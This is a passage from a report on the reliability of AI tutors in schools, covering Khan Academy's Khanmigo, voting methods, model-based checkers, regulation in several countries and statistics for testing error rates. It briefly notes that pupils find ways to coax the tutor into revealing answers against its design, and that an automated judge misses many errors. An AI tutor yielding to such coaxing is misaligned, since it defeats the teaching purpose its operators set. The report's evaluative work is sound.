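Khan Academy reduces this risk by giving its AI tutor, Khanmigo, worked solutions. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, DiCerbo reports that staff reviewed a large set of real conversations and found Khanmigo more accurate when it had exercises, steps, hints and solutions written by people. Khan Academy therefore redesigned it to consult these before replying. When pupils bring a maths problem from elsewhere, Khanmigo has no human-written solution to consult, so a model designed for step-by-step reasoning writes one first, though that solution may be wrong.

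The main drawback is slower replies. The Math Agent used to run on every message in every subject. Udeshi and colleagues cut the typical time to a full reply by about a third by telling it to keep its results under 50 words. Switching it off outside maths courses cut the time by another 6%. Khan Academy reports that the shorter results cut three seconds per reply and that maths accuracy held steady.

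The agent also made the tutor more likely to give the answer away, because at first it worked out the rest of the solution. When Khan Academy restricted it to the steps the pupil had already taken, the tutor gave the answer away 50% less often according to Khan Academy's public account, and 86% less often according to the research paper.

### Asking the model several times

A model that picks its words partly by chance can give different answers to the same question. A tool can therefore ask the model several times and use the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

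In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in late 2022, solve about 75 problems from free algebra and statistics textbooks ten times each. They grouped the ten replies to each problem by final answer and took the largest group, breaking ties at random. Six undergraduates checked the solutions.

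| Subject | Number of problems | Wrong with one answer (%) | Wrong after voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25 | 0 |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47 | 2 |
| College algebra | 11 | 27 | 2 |
| Statistics | 24 | 29 | 13 |

The model is long outdated, so the error rates matter less than the effect of voting. The samples are also small enough that a true error rate of over 10% could still produce no errors in 24 problems.

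Voting among several answers to the same question works when right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. There are many ways to make a mistake in an algebra problem, and they tend to lead to different numbers, so the right answer can get the most votes even with fewer than half of the total.

Taking the majority answer from several attempts fails when most attempts give the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the attempts are independent. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts is right 92% of the time. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time, so voting makes the tool less accurate.

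This probably explains the statistics result. The problems were about independent events (where one doesn't affect the chance of the other) and mutually exclusive events (which can't both happen). A model that confuses the two is likely to do so on most attempts. If a question asks whether two events are independent, there is only one wrong answer, so every wrong answer is the same. Similarly, a model with training text from 2022 could easily answer "China" to the population question ten times out of ten.

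Voting takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer. It is also hard to use for hints or comments on an essay, since two good hints may have nothing in common. But disagreement between attempts is a useful warning sign. If ten attempts give four different answers, the tool could decline to answer or pass the question to a teacher.

Pardos and Bhandari also tested whether people learned from ChatGPT's solutions. They recruited 274 adults online, most well past school age, and gave them a short test before and after practice. Those with ChatGPT's solutions improved by 17.0 percentage points, those with hints written by human tutors by 11.6, and those with no hints by 1.9. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not statistically significant. The ChatGPT group had also started about 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

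This is decent evidence that correct AI-written solutions can teach adults about as well as human-written ones. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT was safe to learn from, because the researchers removed every wrong solution before participants saw it.

### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can check whether the finished reply is faithful to the retrieved passages, or judge from its own knowledge whether the reply is correct.

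TeachMateGPT's checker scores each test question for support from the textbook, relevance and risk of hallucination. It puts the least-supported questions at the top of the teacher's list, but never deletes or rewrites any. Faria and colleagues report that the faithfulness score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 without the checker. That result deserves little weight, because a checker that only flags questions seems unlikely to change their quality.

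Khan Academy has published error rates for a language model that checks a tutor's maths (Udeshi and colleagues). Errors include cases where the tutor rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. Measured against human experts' judgements, the model missed 41% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the cases without one.

Because correct conversations greatly outnumber faulty ones, even a 5% false alarm rate can make most of the judge's flags false. If 2% of 10,000 tutoring conversations contained an error, the judge would catch 118 of the 200 faulty ones and miss 82. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 correct ones, so about four in five of its flags would be false. Khan Academy uses the judge to track error rates and not to block replies, which seems sensible at this accuracy. The researchers plan to improve it with more human-labelled examples.

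A checker may also have the same blind spots as the model it checks. If both models learned from text that ended in 2022, or if the checker relies on a 2021 textbook, it will approve "China" as the world's most populous country.

### Having a person approve each answer

A subject expert who reads every AI draft before the pupil sees it, as in the LearnLM trial, can catch almost any kind of error, including one that depends on what the class has just learned.

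Having people check every answer would take a lot of time. In Pardos and Bhandari's study, checking one of ChatGPT's worked solutions took about 38 seconds. At that speed, checking the 20,000 answers a week in the earlier example of a school with 1,000 pupils would take 209 hours, the full working week of five or six people. The typical solution was 355 words long, more than twice what someone reading at normal speed would get through in 38 seconds, so the checkers presumably went straight to the key steps. That is reasonable for algebra but less so for a history explanation.

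Approving material takes much less time per pupil when many pupils will use it. Checking the whole set of problems took 47 minutes, and after that any number of learners could read the approved solutions. A school could do the same with the questions its pupils ask most often and leave the rest to automatic checks.

### Page references and report buttons

A page reference helps catch an error only if somebody opens the page and compares it with the answer. If pupils don't check, the reference may do harm by making them trust a wrong answer more. Sohn et al. (2025) cite research in which displaying a citation raised people's trust in an answer, even when the source was irrelevant. They also cite a finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support the answer. People who checked those citations trusted the tool much less afterwards.

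A report button has a similar weakness, since learners in the study from Stevens Institute of Technology reported only about 15% of errors. But it can still protect later pupils if someone reads the reports and corrects the source. If ten pupils meet the same error and each independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, there is an 80% chance that at least one will. Report buttons are therefore much more useful for catching a wrong answer key, which affects everyone who attempts the problem, than a mistake in a single conversation.

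### Shorter answers and expressions of doubt

The way a chatbot words its answers affects how many errors learners catch. In a 2026 study of learning in science, technology, engineering and maths, Li and colleagues tested two changes.

The first was to make the chatbot's replies shorter. This helped learners detect errors of logic, presumably because a faulty step is easier to see in a short reply. It did not lead them to use other sources more. Shorter replies are easy to implement and quicker to read, so they seem worth adopting, but they can't help much with a false fact such as "China has the largest population", which is already short and contains no error of logic.

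The second change made the chatbot always express uncertainty. Learners then accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

If a chatbot attaches a warning to every answer, learners can't use the warnings to tell which answers are wrong. If 5% of its answers are wrong and it expresses doubt about all of them, learners can only trust every answer less, including the 95% that are right. Li and colleagues conclude that the warnings need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

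A warning that appeared only on doubtful answers should be more useful. For instance, the tool could show one when the passages cover only part of the question or when repeated attempts disagree. The study didn't test this, and the warning's usefulness would depend on how well the tool detects doubtful answers. Checking for disagreement would miss an outdated model's answer of "China", because the model gives it consistently.

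### Monitoring real conversations

Suppliers can use monitoring to find the kinds of error that keep coming up, although it can't help the first pupil who reads a wrong answer. For example, DiCerbo reports that the staff who read Khanmigo's conversations also found that it sometimes misread graphs and other images. Khan Academy then wrote text descriptions of its graphics for the tutor to use, which should prevent such errors on every exercise with a picture.

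Khan Academy has too many conversations to read by hand, so it mostly relies on automatic measures. It tracks the percentage of conversations with a maths error, how long pupils wait, how often the tutor gives away the answer, and whether pupils get the next problem right without help. To test a change, it randomly assigns conversations to the old or new version for a week or two. Its tests between October 2025 and April 2026 covered more than 15 million conversations.

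Random assignment matters because the pupils change as well as the tool. Khanmigo's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, when pupils were using it by choice and probably more motivated. A supplier that compared December with October might have wrongly attributed the improvement to its latest update.

The judge that counts maths errors is unreliable, so Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for its known mistakes. In the simplest version of such a correction, if the judge flags a share s of conversations, misses a share m of the errors and raises false alarms at a rate f, the true error rate is

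(s − f) / (1 − m − f)

With Khan Academy's figures for m and f, a flag rate of 6.1% implies that 2% of conversations contain an error. If the false alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flag rate would imply an error rate of 3.8%. When errors are rare, a small uncertainty about the judge's accuracy makes a large difference to the estimate. Comparisons between two versions are more reliable because the same judge marks both. The report that accuracy "held steady" is therefore fairly good evidence against a large increase in errors, but little evidence of how common they were to begin with.

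Pupils also adapt to the tool. Some try to coax Khanmigo into giving away answers. Udeshi and colleagues found that after each improvement, pupils soon discovered new ways to do this and part of the gain disappeared. A tool tested in September may therefore behave differently by March.

Monitoring may find other problems more often than wrong answers. *EduWild* (2026) analysed 900 real conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's instructions more often than they gave incorrect content, and they often overloaded learners or asked several questions at once. The researchers then added controls aimed at these failures and tested them with 200 people acting as learners. Targeted failures per conversation fell by 65%, with overload and multiple questions falling the most. A school that checks only facts would miss these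 problems, though fixing them doesn't make the chatbot's facts more accurate.

### Teaching pupils about chatbots' flaws

Pupils use many tools that their school did not choose and can't monitor, so only the pupils themselves can catch wrong answers there. Some schools have started to teach them how. Associated Press' *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* describes preparations in Charleston County, South Carolina, a district with 50,000 pupils. At a training session for teachers in August 2026, the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world. It labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and replaced Libya with a country called "Africa". She recommended the demonstration as a way to keep pupils from trusting these tools too much.

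The demonstration is memorable, but it may teach pupils to look for gibberish. Any pupil can see that "Sopth" is not a country, but the errors that mislead learners are fluent and plausible, so looking for gibberish won't reveal them. The demonstration will also stop working as image tools improve, and a perfect map might leave the class more trusting than before.

The district's course for pupils addresses the problem more directly. It uses familiar tasks, such as getting help with a research paper, to show that a chatbot can invent studies and present them with no sign of doubt. It teaches pupils to "always verify any factual information". The training was just beginning that August, so there were no results to report.

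There is some evidence from schools that warning pupils about possible errors changes what they do, though not necessarily as intended. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, gave 252 school students one of two versions of a maths tutoring program, which worked identically except that one included a warning that the on-screen tutor might make mistakes. The students who saw the warning asked for significantly more hints.

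A single warning message changed the students' behaviour and took almost no effort to add. But asking for hints is not the same as checking an answer, and the hints came from the same system the students had just been warned about. They may have wanted more information before committing to an answer, or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work.

Pupils can also practise finding errors with a teacher there to confirm what the mistake was. David Dai, who teaches eighth-grade maths in Alabama, told Schwartz that he asks his pupils to explain how and why a solution went wrong, and encourages them to check AI answers in the same way. This exercise suits maths especially well because pupils can often verify a solution by working through it. They can't work out by reasoning alone that India has overtaken China in population, so in geography the equivalent exercise is to look up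 the date of the source.

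## Who checks that a tool is reliable enough for schools?

A pupil or teacher can catch a single wrong answer, but neither can tell how often a tool is wrong across thousands of conversations. Someone has to measure the error rate and give schools the evidence, which is known as assurance. In England, the European Union and the United States, this job still falls mostly to the company that sells the tool. None of the three appears to set a maximum error rate for tools that answer pupils' questions.

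### What each checker can see

The tool's developer has the most information, including the conversations, the passages the search returned and the instructions given to the model, so it can trace a wrong answer to its cause. But it also has a product to sell, and it decides which results to publish. Many developers build on another company's model, so even they may not know exactly what changed in that model's latest version.

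An education ministry can demand evidence from every supplier and test all their tools with the same questions, but officials often check documents instead. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, told the UK parliament that such checks "do not test whether systems operate safely in real-world conditions". It wants independent audits of how systems behave. The institute carries out audits itself, so it has an interest in recommending them. But its criticism also applies to accuracy, because a supplier's policy on correcting errors doesn't show how many errors its tool makes.

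A school district, or a group of schools in England, can write conditions into its contract and check the tool's answers against its own curriculum. Many lack the staff to do this well. *Schools need clearer support on making edtech decisions* (Education Business, 2026) describes an Education Policy Institute report, based on two private roundtables, that found large differences in how schools evaluate technology. School leaders said they were short of evidence, money and confidence.

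Independent testers can compare competing products without a stake in the result, but they usually see only the replies, not the searches behind them. Some certify how a company works instead of testing its answers. Digital Promise's *A new certification to empower informed AI product procurement* (2025) announces a US certificate for "Responsibly Designed AI", which 39 district leaders, school staff, technologists and researchers helped to design. The certificate usefully identifies products whose makers have taken steps to reduce risks, but it does not give an error rate.

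Of these checkers, only the teacher knows what the class learned last week, so the teacher may be the only one to notice an answer that is true but doesn't fit the course. But teachers see too few answers to estimate an error rate.

### England's product safety standards

The main official text in England is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026. It has 13 headings, from filtering to mental health, and accuracy isn't one of them. Several of its expectations still bear on wrong answers:

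- Suppliers should state what the product is for, including the subject and the age of its users, and support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence".
- They should test it with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions or models before release.
- The product should consistently perform as intended.
- It should record pupils' prompts and its own responses, and suppliers should have a formal process for complaints about safety.
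- It should not express absolute or unjustified confidence.

These leave suppliers a lot of discretion. A supplier has to support a claim about accuracy only if it makes one, and it decides what "as intended" means. The tests of new models are meant "to ensure safety compliance", so a supplier could satisfy them without counting wrong answers. The line about unjustified confidence comes closest to addressing wrong answers that sound fluent, but it concerns how the tool words an answer, not whether the answer is right.

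Under the standards, tutors should also begin with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a real attempt, so that pupils think for themselves. As a side effect, the tutor's error rate per message will look better.

It isn't yet obvious how to meet some of the standards. The University of Oxford is developing an online guide with the department, and has asked for imagined products and conversations to illustrate the standards in its *Call for Submissions*.

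The government wants to certify ed tech products. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports on a consultation announced on 10 November 2026. The department would run the scheme and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutors, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), and companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". Certification would focus on safety requirements, so unless the final version adds a test of accuracy, a certified AI tutor could still give pupils outdated answers, such as that China has the world's largest population.

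A separate pilot looked at products' effects on teaching and learning. Under the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026), companies submit a portfolio of evidence and a trained panel judges it. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that many firms made claims about their products and that most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate". These findings are about impact, so they don't show that the products were inaccurate, but they do suggest that asking suppliers for robust evidence is not enough to get it.

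### England's plan for AI tutors

In January 2026, the government announced that AI tutors could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils and promised that schools would have the tools by the end of 2027 (press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). The tools are for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) and will cover English, maths, science and modern foreign languages, according to an April press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*.

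In June the government chose eight companies to share £2.88 million equally. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, names them as Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity Tech. Google and Eedi also ran the LearnLM trial.

The money pays for research, not for tutors in schools. According to the contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the government would buy any finished tools separately. The notice describes the AI tutors already on the market as limited in "quantity, scope and evidence base". The eight companies will also help write a national standard for AI tutors, which the government will own and share with their competitors. The eight companies know the technology well, but they will presumably want to sell products under that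 standard, so somebody else should set any limit on errors.

The plan includes new national benchmarks to check that AI tools are accurate, age appropriate and safe, according to the April press release. Hundreds of teachers are helping to write example classroom conversations and marking criteria. In summer 2026, the government's project page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, listed the benchmarks as in the "discovery" phase and said they were not yet intended as a guide to which tools are suitable for schools.

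The benchmarks test the models used in the tools. A model could do very well on them, and a product that uses it could still give wrong answers because it searches an outdated textbook or splits a page in the wrong place. Schools would also need a test of the finished product.

Teachers supervise the pilot of the AI tutors in schools, but Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the tools are for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". At home nobody will correct a wrong answer, so pupils could get worse results than the pilot suggests. Acland-Hood also said that the government won't go ahead if the tools don't work.

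The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 tutors, objects to this lack of oversight, Kenney reports. Its president, John Nichols, says that one teacher couldn't look at every interaction in detail, and the association wants smaller trials before a national programme. AI tutors might replace its members' work, though its argument doesn't depend on that. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, quotes experts who consider the evidence "in its infancy".

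*Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises a more basic objection from the education researcher Ben Williamson, one that better accuracy figures wouldn't resolve. The programme moves from prototype to pilot to national standard, and Williamson argues that this leaves out public debate about whether schools should have AI tutors at all.

### The European Union

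The EU's AI Act does contain a duty on accuracy, but it probably won't apply to a tool that only answers questions. The duty covers "high-risk" systems. In education, the Act lists four high-risk uses:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what the pupil learns next
- assessing the level of education a person should receive or can access
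- monitoring pupils for cheating in tests

A chatbot that looks up India's population in a textbook does none of these. An AI tutor that grades the pupil's answer and uses the grade to choose the next exercise seems to fall under the second. Many products do both, and adding a quiz to a chatbot could change its legal position.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number for schools. The company must state that level, and how it was measured, in the system's instructions. Companies assess their own educational systems before sale, with no outside body involved. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

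### The United States

By August 2026, 37 US states had published guidance on AI in schools. Such guidance generally advises teachers and pupils to check AI answers, and leaves the choice of tools to districts. Ohio and Tennessee go further by legally requiring school districts to adopt a policy on AI, but a district can comply without testing any AI tools.

There seems to be no binding federal or state limit on how often an AI tutor may be wrong. The closest equivalents are state textbook rules, such as the Texas requirement that approved materials be free from factual error. Those rules depend on reviewers being able to read the whole product in advance, which they can't do with a chatbot because it writes its answers only when students ask questions.

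Consumer law offers some protection against false advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was only 53% accurate on general text when tested. The same law could apply to an AI tutor sold as "99.9% accurate". Like England's standards, it does little about a supplier that gives no accuracy figure.

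### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried official approval on a national scale. In November 2024 its education ministry announced that 76 AI textbooks had passed government screening, and schools began using them in March 2025 for maths, English and computer science. Pupils worked on tablets, and the software offered help and adjusted exercises to each of them.

In August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the books from textbooks to optional supplementary material. That October, the news site Rest of World reported that the number of schools using them had fallen from about 4,100 to about 2,100. It also reported complaints about factual errors, technical faults, privacy risks and extra work for teachers. There seems to be no published count of the errors, so the books' accuracy can't be compared with that of printed textbooks or other AI tutors.

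Accuracy was probably not the main reason for the decision. The Assembly had already passed a similar law in December 2024, before any class had used the books, but the acting president vetoed it. Opponents were then worried about screen time, cost, privacy and the lack of evidence that the books would help pupils learn. The second law passed after the opposition party had won the presidency. Errors in the classroom may have added to the case against the books later.

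Kang Kyung-sook, a member of the Assembly, told Rest of World that reviewers had three months to screen the AI textbooks, compared with nine for printed ones. That looks like too little time, since reviewers have to test the software's responses as well as read the content.

### What adequate evidence would look like

Evidence that a tool is reliable has to start from a claim that somebody could prove wrong. For example, a supplier could claim that a tool using a named version of the model and the 2024 edition of the textbook makes factual errors in fewer than 1% of its answers when Year 9 pupils ask geography questions in English. The claim has to include these details because a different subject, model or book could change the result. A general description such as "accurate and trusted by teachers" is too vague to test.

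The test questions should come from real pupils, whose wording is messier than that of questions written for a test. England's standards already expect products to record prompts, so a supervised pilot can supply the questions, and the supplier only has to remove personal details. A tester should draw them at random, since a supplier choosing its own examples will be tempted to leave out the awkward ones. A random sample will include few questions about recently changed facts or topics the textbook doesn't cover, so those need their own test set, with results reported separately.

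People who know the subject and the course should mark the answers, ideally two working independently. They can record whether each answer is true, whether the cited page supports it and whether it fits what the class is learning. A language model is a poor substitute for now. The one that checks Khanmigo's maths missed 41% of the errors. Human markers also miss errors, and the tester can estimate how many by including a few answers with known mistakes.

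An overall error rate can hide a serious weakness. If a tool gives 9,000 maths answers with an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 history answers with an error rate of 5%, its overall rate is 0.59%, which is far from the rate in either subject. Results by age and language matter for the same reason, particularly because learners in the Stevens study who were working in a second language were less likely to report a chatbot's errors. Research on school technology rarely provides this detail. Of 56 research reviews described in Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown*, only four specifically included children with special educational needs, and almost none looked at differences by gender or family background.

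The supplier then has to repeat the test whenever the model or the corpus changes. This can take less work than the first round, because the supplier can put the same questions to both versions and have experts mark only the answers whose content differs. An independent tester should keep some of the questions secret, or the supplier may tune the tool to pass.

### How many answers to mark

Suppose experts mark n answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, and errors were independent, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability has to be 5% or less:

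(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an error rate of 0.1%, p is 0.001 and n is about 3,000. The number goes up if the experts find any errors:

| To show that the error rate is below | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
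|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

With the LearnLM trial's five errors, showing a rate below 0.1% would have taken about 10,500 drafts instead of 3,617.

A tool that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without an error. Marking 6,294 answers and allowing two errors raises that chance to 39%. A supplier that wants to be confident of passing needs a much larger sample or a tool with an error rate far below the limit.

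The calculation also assumes that the markers catch every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in 3,000 answers shows only that the error rate is below 0.2%. Repeating questions adds little evidence if the tool gives much the same reply each time. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but finding no errors in them then shows little more than finding none in 300, which is enough to show that the error rate is below 1%.

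Testing a tool separately for five subjects, three age groups and two languages means testing 30 combinations. Checking each against an error limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, or 90,000 in total. At 38 seconds an answer, the time Pardos and Bhandari's checkers took for algebra, one marker would need 950 hours. A limit of 1% for each combination takes about 9,000 answers in total and 95 hours. If none of the 9,000 contained an error, and the sample matched the mix of questions pupils ask, they would also show that the overall error rate was below about 0.03%. This seems a more sensible requirement than 0.1% for every combination.

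### How strict should approval be?

The argument for strict approval is that children shouldn't have to discover a tool's errors themselves. They are bad at spotting errors, and they have little choice about using a tool when their school tells them to. England's plan is aimed at disadvantaged pupils, who are less likely to have a private tutor to correct a wrong explanation. South Korea's experience is also a warning against haste, because once teachers and parents had lost confidence in its AI textbooks, later improvements were unlikely to restore it.

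Slow approval also does harm, though it is harder to see. Pupils keep asking AI questions while officials deliberate. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* cites a National Literacy Trust finding that two thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds use AI to support their literacy and learning. Most use general chatbots that nobody at their school has tested. A long process may also keep a better model out of classrooms while pupils keep using the old one. Google or Pearson can also bear the cost of marking tens of thousands of answers more easily than a small company can.

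Whether waiting for approval helps or harms pupils depends largely on how the new tool compares with what they already use. Suppose approval takes 30 weeks, during which a pupil asks general chatbots 600 questions and gets 18 wrong answers, an error rate of 3%. A school tool that is wrong 2% of the time would have given 12 wrong answers, so the delay did harm. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, it would have given 30, so the delay helped. These rates are invented, and a real comparison requires testing both the tool and the chatbots. The benefit or harm is also smaller if pupils keep using ChatGPT once they have the school tool, as many probably will.

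Approving tools in stages avoids some of this. About 300 answers without an error, enough to show an error rate below 1%, might justify a trial in which a teacher reads the replies. The trial would then produce the thousands of real questions needed for a stricter test, and pupils would use the tool at home only if it passed. England's programme also has stages, but its public timetable gives their dates without any error rates.

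Better evidence on general chatbots is coming. The Education Endowment Foundation is recruiting English secondary schools for three randomised trials in spring and summer 2027. One will test Google Gemini's guided mode for Year 9 maths homework over six weeks, in up to 51 schools. Another, in up to 63 schools, will compare guided and standard chatbots with ordinary revision in Year 10 science. The third will test what Year 9 pupils remember of biology about three weeks later, and how well they judge when to leave a task to AI. The trials are designed to measure learning, so they won't show how often the chatbots were wrong unless the researchers also mark the replies.
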